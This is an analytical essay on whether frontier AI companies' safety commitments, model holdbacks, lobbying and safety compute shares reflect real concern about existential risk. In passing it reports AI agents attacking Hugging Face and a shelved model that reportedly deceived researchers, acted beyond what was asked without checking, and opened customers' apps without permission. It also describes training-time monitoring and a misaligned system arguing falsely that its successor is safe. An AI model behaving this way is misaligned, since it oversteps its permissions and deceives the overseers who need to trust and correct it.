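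OpenAI's rules are the strictest of the three on paper, but under a much-criticised exception, it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival. In ordinary cases at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who can waive a safeguard would also have to explain a missed launch to investors.

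OpenAI is also replacing its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began the revision because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be stricter than the current framework, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. The company outlined its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, though it does not seem to have published the new framework yet.

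### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the plainest promise in the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3 (2026) replaced that promise with two lists, one of what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own.

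Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which is close to the reason its leaders give for building AI at all. It added three practical problems. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ended there were stronger models. Second, the US government had moved slowly on safety. Third, some safeguards for more advanced models looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, says that its highest standard for protecting model weights is not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

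Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem when it could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals the public can judge it by. But it calls those goals non-binding, and outside review of the risk reports is required only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

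Critics replied that a promise to stop is only useful when stopping is expensive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Semafor quotes a board member's view that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", meaning binding itself in advance. Yet one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. The old policy was never quite that binding, since it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached a threshold first. But Anthropic would have had to invoke and defend that exception, and in version 3 it became the normal case.

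The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic has twice relaxed a rule just as it was about to matter. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The earlier and smaller case was in May 2025, when Anthropic removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it brought its stricter security standard into force. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that a few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk of a biological attack, which came mostly from large numbers of users.

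In July 2026 Anthropic also changed its threshold for a "highly capable" model. It specified that a model would not cross the threshold if the overall rate of AI progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, so a constant rate doesn't count. But AI could now be doing most of the work of AI research without triggering the promise to delay.

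The new policy is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders fear AI, since even a company that sincerely fears it may see little point in stopping alone. It is much better evidence about the value of voluntary promises, because a company with an unusually strong reputation for safety dropped its central promise after two and a half years, before keeping it had ever required a major sacrifice. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that.

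The Future of Life Institute reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds.

### Models that companies held back

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations that could repair them. Amodei puts the delay in public release at four months. Anthropic does not seem to have published what this cost, but its revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If public access would have added 5% to that, the delay would have cost about $1.1 billion. The true figure may be lower, because the company was smaller in the spring.

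The delay probably did protect people for a while. OpenAI had a comparable model by August, which gave defenders a few months to fix their systems first. But Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos against hospitals or banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably a government ban, and some of the victims would have been its own customers. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that such choices were expensive but holds that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A company indifferent to safety might have delayed Mythos too, though perhaps not for as long.

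OpenAI had to act on its framework in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also begun to monitor models' internal activity and actions much more closely during training. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

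That is a substantial recurring cost, and OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its frontier research. But most of the chips taken from Astra went to other models, so OpenAI mainly lost time. Any company whose agents had just broken into another firm would have secured its systems, if only to avoid a second scandal. That motive makes it harder to explain why OpenAI held the largest run until there was better evidence of alignment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and the company released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. The framework therefore worked roughly as intended, but it delayed the model by weeks.

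At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and expected it to do more complex work with less help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

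These faults are much more relevant to loss of control than hacking ability is. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover what a model can do, not whether it is honest, so the decision to shelve the model seems to have been a judgement call rather than an automatic halt. OpenAI also confirmed the news only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

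The sacrifice was modest, however. OpenAI had released three GPT-6 models that month, as Gangwar notes, so it had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to fix GPT-6.1, because an agent that opens customers' apps without permission is a bad product. But a company that cared only about its business customers might have shipped the model with a warning and corrected it later, as software companies often do.

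Holding back a release also reduces the risk of misuse much more than the risk of losing control of the model. Criminals cannot use a model that only OpenAI's staff can access, but the model can still deceive those staff and help build its successor. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether or not a model stayed inside the company. The August pause in training is better evidence of concern about loss of control than either delayed launch.

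### The Pentagon dispute and lobbying

Anthropic's riskiest dispute was with the US government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Amodei held out for a week in February 2026 before the Trump administration announced a government-wide ban on the company. The Pentagon also moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

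Anthropic lost less than it might have. According to Nonzero, the dispute made Amodei a hero to civil libertarians, opponents of Trump and many people in AI safety. Dubach mentions a federal injunction in March that gave the company some relief. But Amodei could not have counted on either outcome when he refused, and the Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, was the smallest part of what he put at risk. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence of principle than the lost contract alone would suggest. Keeping a person in charge of weapons also has at least some bearing on human control. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

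A company's lobbying can reveal more about its belief in existential risk than a unilateral pause can. A law that binds every company removes the excuse that rivals would carry on, so a company that sincerely believes in the risk should welcome one, especially the parts that restrict the company itself.

On this measure Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the state passed, at a time when regulation was politically dangerous for the company. In August he endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). But a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than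 no bill. *What could be more topical on the EAF* had already accused Anthropic of lobbying to kill and water down regulation.

Amodei's November proposals look much better because they add mandatory risk assessments and audits to the speed limits and leave states mostly free to go further. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position, or the leaked draft was a first offer that the company thought Congress might accept. It is also easier for Anthropic to outline proposals in an essay than to defend a bill that conflicts with its commercial interests.

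The other developers have done less to support binding rules. The Future of Life Institute advises both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

In July, Nvidia's chief executive led a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse to sign. Anthropic had a commercial reason to refuse, since free models compete with its products, but Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and they signed. Safety is a plausible reason for the difference, because developers can't recall an open-weight model that proves dangerous.

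### Weighing Anthropic's record

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published nine criticisms of Anthropic and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money and improved safety, and said they far outweighed Calvin's criticisms. He considered the first four criticisms to be about ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the frameworks as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

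The table applies the costly-signal test to both lists.

| Cited by | What Anthropic did | Does it separate a sincere company from an insincere one? |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | Set up a team to design its own chips | No. Either would want cheaper chips |
| Calvin | Made compute deals worth $500 billion | No. Either needs them to stay at the frontier |
| Calvin | Had Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks | Barely. It adds to the danger, but so do rivals' agents |
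| Calvin | Spent heavily on compute to speed up AI research | Slightly, against sincerity |
| Calvin | Dropped its unilateral promise to stop | Slightly, against. Stopping alone may be futile |
| Calvin | Wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance | Somewhat, against. Binding rules on internal use would have cost little |
| Calvin | Told Congress that a misconfiguration explained Claude's hacking | Somewhat, against, though it later retreated |
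| Calvin | Said "you can't do safety from second place" | No. Either would say it |
| Calvin | Drafted a bill that would limit state laws and make federal blocks difficult | Yes, against. It could have asked for stricter rules on everyone |
| Amodei | Supported SB 53 and other state laws | Somewhat, in favour |
| Amodei | Filtered biological questions very strictly | Somewhat, in favour. It annoys paying scientists |
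| Amodei | Delayed Mythos | Somewhat, in favour. Liability explains part of it |
| Amodei | Published *Policy on the AI Exponential* | No. Essays are cheap |
| Amodei | Defied the Pentagon | Yes, but mostly on other principles |
| Amodei | Supported export controls on chips | Barely. They also hold back Chinese rivals |
| Amodei | Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Slightly, in favour. It lost revenue but pleased Washington |
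| Amodei | Published long reports on its models' risks | Slightly, in favour. Rivals publish them too |
| Amodei | Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Barely. Generosity is not fear of extinction |

Under SB 53, California can fine large developers that don't follow the safety framework they publish. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for this law, so the state can't fine it under SB 53 for departing from its more ambitious voluntary policy. According to Calvin, the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally, where much of the danger from self-improving AI would arise. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its own document for the same legal purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, though it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

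Amodei's best defence of Anthropic's biological filters is that the company acted on evidence. It had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models to develop weapons. A company concerned only with its reputation would also block obviously dangerous requests, but it would have less reason to accept filters that reject many legitimate ones.

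Counting the items on each side would be misleading because many share a cause. The chips, the compute deals, the spending on AI research and the remark about second place all follow from one decision to compete at the frontier. Amodei likewise attributes a good fraction of Calvin's list to the race-to-the-top strategy. People who reject that strategy should count it against Anthropic once, not four times. Similarly, Amodei's two items about China reflect a single political outlook.

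Whether these actions suggest that Anthropic is sincere depends heavily on judgement. Suppose someone starts out thinking Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. They think a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to delay Mythos, twice as likely to filter biology so strictly and half as likely to send Congress that draft bill. If these three items are treated as independent evidence, the odds of sincerity rise to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the person then decides that fear of lawsuits would have forced any company to delay Mythos, the odds fall back to even.

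On balance, the exchange favours the view that Anthropic's concern is real. The best evidence for that view is hard to explain as advertising alone, and most of what Calvin cites is also what a worried company might do. But Calvin's strongest evidence shows a company keeping its freedom to act when laws or its own rules might take it away. That fits leaders who fear AI and trust themselves more than anyone else to handle it. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

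### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which appears twice a year, is the most thorough outside comparison of the developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They used public documents, research, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. The existential safety grade is meant to measure how well a company is preparing for AI that people might not be able to control.

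| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

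The three companies whose leaders talk most about existential risk are the only ones not graded F on it. But the differences among them are small, and the reviewers judged even their best efforts "entirely inadequate". The reviewers complained, among other things, that much of the work, such as interpretability and reading a model's reasoning, could at best detect a dangerous model, not prevent one.

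Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed framework with provisions on loss of control. The reviewers still gave it an F for existential safety and criticised it for enforcing a former employee's non-disparagement agreement. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It has published thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one, so a dangerous test result need not change anything. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI is the clearest example of a company whose conduct doesn't match what its leader says, because Musk has issued warnings for years.

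None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, although Z.ai promised in Seoul in 2024 to write one. The reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, and called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity". They did credit Z.ai with some safety research and plans for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Deferring to the state might be reasonable if the state had strict rules on loss of control, but outsiders can learn very little from it about what the companies' leaders believe.

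The grades reward disclosure as well as safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Those four ranked lowest. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may itself raise a company's grade, since reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

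The grades also depend on the panel's views. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, and several reviewers are known for their concern about existential risk. Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, founded Encode, where Calvin works. People who expect monitoring to solve the problem would probably give the leading companies better marks for existential safety. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The text of the published summary gives C− as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in its table is D+.

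Small changes in the letter grades therefore mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If the six areas count equally, one reviewer could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI's mark in one area by a full letter. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too large for a change like that to explain.

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the summer grades reflect version 3 of Anthropic's framework and the dispute with the Pentagon, but not OpenAI's August pause, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's draft bill.

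## How large a safety share would match the risk

Whether Anthropic's 6% is too low depends on the standard. Researchers have proposed several standards, which differ in what they count, what they divide it by and how much reasoning supports the number.

### One third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, released in 2023 and published in final form in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that developers can make AI more capable by training bigger models with more computing power, but can't make it safe that way. A more capable system may be better at exploiting flaws in safety tests. Safety therefore needs dedicated research, but only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about it. They also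 thought that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend much more than companies did in 2023, but they don't show that the right share is a third rather than a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe the proposed amount as comparable to spending on capabilities, so they seem to have wanted something near parity. The one-third figure is the shared judgement of 25 prominent researchers, not the result of a calculation. It also covers more than existential risk, including work on reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled influence campaigns, so a company could meet it and still do little about loss of control.

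### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project would set minimums for compute instead of money. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and a minimum of about 5%, rising to 25%, for published safety research. Once the safety minimum reached 25%, at most 5% would be left for capabilities. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits. Most of the slowdown in capabilities would come from the customer minimum. The group chose a low starting point for safety so that little would go wrong even if companies used all of the safety compute for capabilities.

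Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has also suggested a simpler rule of 80% for customers and 20% for R&D, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. That rule would limit research without reserving any of it for safety, so the safety share could be anything from zero to 20%. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes incentives for companies to move resources to customers or safety research, but only after automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk.

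Even the AI Futures Project considers fixed shares second best to a ceiling on the risk itself, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A constant limit on research compute adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is most useful near the end, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. Even that risk ceiling is very high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, calculates that a danger of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.

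No American rule requires any of these shares. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for monitoring, independent audits and oversight by board committees but does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

### A model of what a safety share buys

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works out how much a larger safety share would reduce the risk and where the extra compute should come from. He models one company from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months, with 50% going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

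Better models speed up capabilities research, but extra compute has diminishing returns. If the company halves the share it gives to capabilities research, the pace falls to about 71% of what it would have been, and the company finishes 4.1 months late.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The danger in any month is (h + kv) × e^(−S), where h is the danger from a month's use of a model of a given ability, k is the danger of each step up in ability, v is the speed of those steps, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If 5% of compute goes to safety, S grows fast enough to halve the danger at any given level of ability about every eight months.

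Half of this learning comes from studying the models a company has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. To double the speed, the company would have to give safety 45% of its compute, as much as all its customers use.

A company can take extra safety compute from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves them with less service but doesn't delay new abilities. Taking it from capabilities research slows progress, so the company knows more about safety by the time each dangerous ability arrives. But the company also spends longer exposed to each risky model, and customers wait longer for better ones. At the allocation Gan examines most closely, taking a percentage point of compute from capabilities research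 reduces total danger by 25% more than taking it from customers.

That doesn't settle whether the compute should come from customers or from capabilities research, because delaying the research may also hurt customers more than taking compute from them now. If all the research chips can switch to serving customers when the research ends, a delay postpones a big improvement in service, and taking the compute from customers now does less harm. If the chips can't switch, a delay hurts customers much less, and capabilities research should contribute some of the compute.

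The answer also depends on how a company already divides its compute. If capabilities research takes more than about 64% of the total, slowing it is the cheaper option in either case. According to Gan, Anthropic's S-1 implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. He concludes that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. But the remaining 73% also includes free users, safety research and internal use, so capabilities research's share could be below 64%.

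The main comparison allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The last two rows of the table allow larger losses and also let the company slow capabilities research, assuming its chips can later serve customers.

| Loss of service | Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full speed, 5% for safety | 75% | None |
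| 11.5% | 14.8% for safety throughout | 58% | None |
| 11.5% | Much more for safety early on | 51% | None |
| 34.5% | Safety early, slower research | 34% | 1.0 months |
| 69.1% | Safety early, slower research | 21% | 2.8 months |

In the third row, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts the share to 5% by halfway through the growth in ability. What it learns early protects against nearly all the later danger, and using compute for safety early takes less service away from customers because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same loss of service lowers it to about 14%.

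The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 75% comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, which stressed its uncertainty. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, another figure from the same illustration. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so its results aren't evidence that it does. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, perhaps because a system still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continued at full strength, giving safety about 15% of compute throughout would still leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

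The model also doesn't identify the right safety share. The 14.8% is the share that an 11.5% loss of service allows, and Gan chose the 11.5%. People who think the risk is larger have reason to accept a larger loss, but the model doesn't determine how much larger.

The lesson about timing is more useful. It can still fit the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5% and rise to 25%, provided governments test the 5% minimum before AI fully automates coding, which is when the 18 months begin. Waiting could also make sense if AI helps a great deal with safety research. In the model, the productivity of safety work relative to customer use would have to rise more than about threefold over the period before shifting safety work towards the end could be worthwhile.

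### The measured share against each standard

The standards use different totals, so the table shows each as a share of R&D compute and of all compute. Where a standard doesn't specify R&D's share of all compute, the conversion uses an assumed R&D share of between half and four-fifths.

| Share for safety | Of R&D compute | Of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | 6% | 3% to 5% |
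| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 6% to 10% | 5% |
| Gan, constant share for an 11.5% loss of service | 23% | 15% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | 17% to 27% |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 83% | 25% |

When the standards are measured against the same total, the AI Futures Project's 25% looks the most demanding, even though a third of R&D is a larger fraction. The AI Futures Project's proposal would give safety five times as much compute as capabilities, while the one-third standard would give it half as much.

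Anthropic's share is close to the starting minimum and far below the other proposed shares. To reach a third of R&D compute without cutting capabilities research, it would need nearly eight times as much safety compute. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic defined safety research narrowly, while Bengio and colleagues included a wide range of safety and ethics research and were talking about budgets, which also pay salaries. But the AI Futures Project would count only published research and donated compute, so Anthropic's share might be lower under its rules.

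### The case against aiming for a share

Much safety research needs few chips. Once a company has funded every promising safety experiment, raising the minimum compute for safety will only fund worse ones. Suppose Anthropic had 500 safety researchers and gave them 25% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Each would have about $5 million to spend on computing every three months, and many would probably run out of good ideas before they spent it all.

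Training skilled researchers also takes a long time. If the number of technical safety researchers keeps growing by 21% a year, it will rise by about a third over 18 months, while compute in Gan's model grows eightfold. If safety's share of compute stayed constant, each researcher would have six times as much, and safety work would be increasingly limited by a shortage of people who can tell which experiments are worth running.

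Some work also advances both safety and capabilities. Gan tested how much risk a regulator would add by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research would be added little risk in the cases he tried, at most 0.15 percentage points in the main comparison. Not knowing whether it would also advance capabilities added up to 5.9 points, mainly because faster progress would have left room to spend more on safety. Companies could also meet a minimum share mostly with work they would have done anyway. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, companies have had stronger commercial reasons to keep their agents under control, and they would presumably count that work first.

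These objections apply more strongly to a rule about chips than to a rule about money. A company that has run out of useful experiments can still train researchers, pay universities or fund independent testers. The AI Futures Project's option of donating compute also partly answers the objections, since most technical safety researchers seem to work outside the frontier developers and have far fewer chips. The AI Futures Project also points out that some safety methods need large amounts of compute, either for experiments beforehand or for monitoring models in use. AI agents may ease the shortage of skilled people, but only where someone can check the agents' work.

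Diminishing returns don't justify stopping at 6% either. In Gan's model, each increase in the safety share reduces risk by less than the one before, but raising the share from 5% to 14.8% still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. The decision should depend on how much the next chip would contribute to safety compared with its value elsewhere, and no developer seems to have published an estimate of that.

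### The case that research needs more time

Other critics think the size of the safety share hardly matters while capabilities advance at full speed. Carlsmith argues more moderately that safety progress takes time, and that developers who don't make enough progress at each stage to make the next one safe will fail, however sincerely they tried. Amodei calls for pacing for the same reason. Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment, but not in three months, and he expects them to run out of time.

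Some critics go further and argue that AI can't do the research quickly enough. They say a system that isn't superhuman can't solve the problem, and a superhuman system with the wrong goals won't honestly help people correct those goals. If they are right, more compute for automated safety research would achieve nothing.

This dilemma is weak because it assumes that nothing useful lies between the two cases. An AI system might be able to find flaws in a monitoring method, or run thousands of experiments that people can check, well before it could take over anything. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research helps a lot. The critics have a stronger argument about research that people can't easily check. A misaligned system could produce a convincing but wrong argument that its successor is safe, and more compute would only produce more such arguments.

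Slowing down helps only if someone uses the extra time well. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no knowledge, moving compute from capabilities to safety increases the danger, because the company spends longer with each risky model. If the research works but is less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, taking compute from capabilities still protects people less than taking it from serving customers.

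However, the model can't test the critics' strongest proposal, which is to halt development until the problem is solved. The model requires the company to reach AI that surpasses the experts no more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake it. People who think an international agreement could hold rivals back will reject that deadline, while those who think it couldn't, including Amodei, who calls a halt infeasible, have more reason to care how companies use the months they have.
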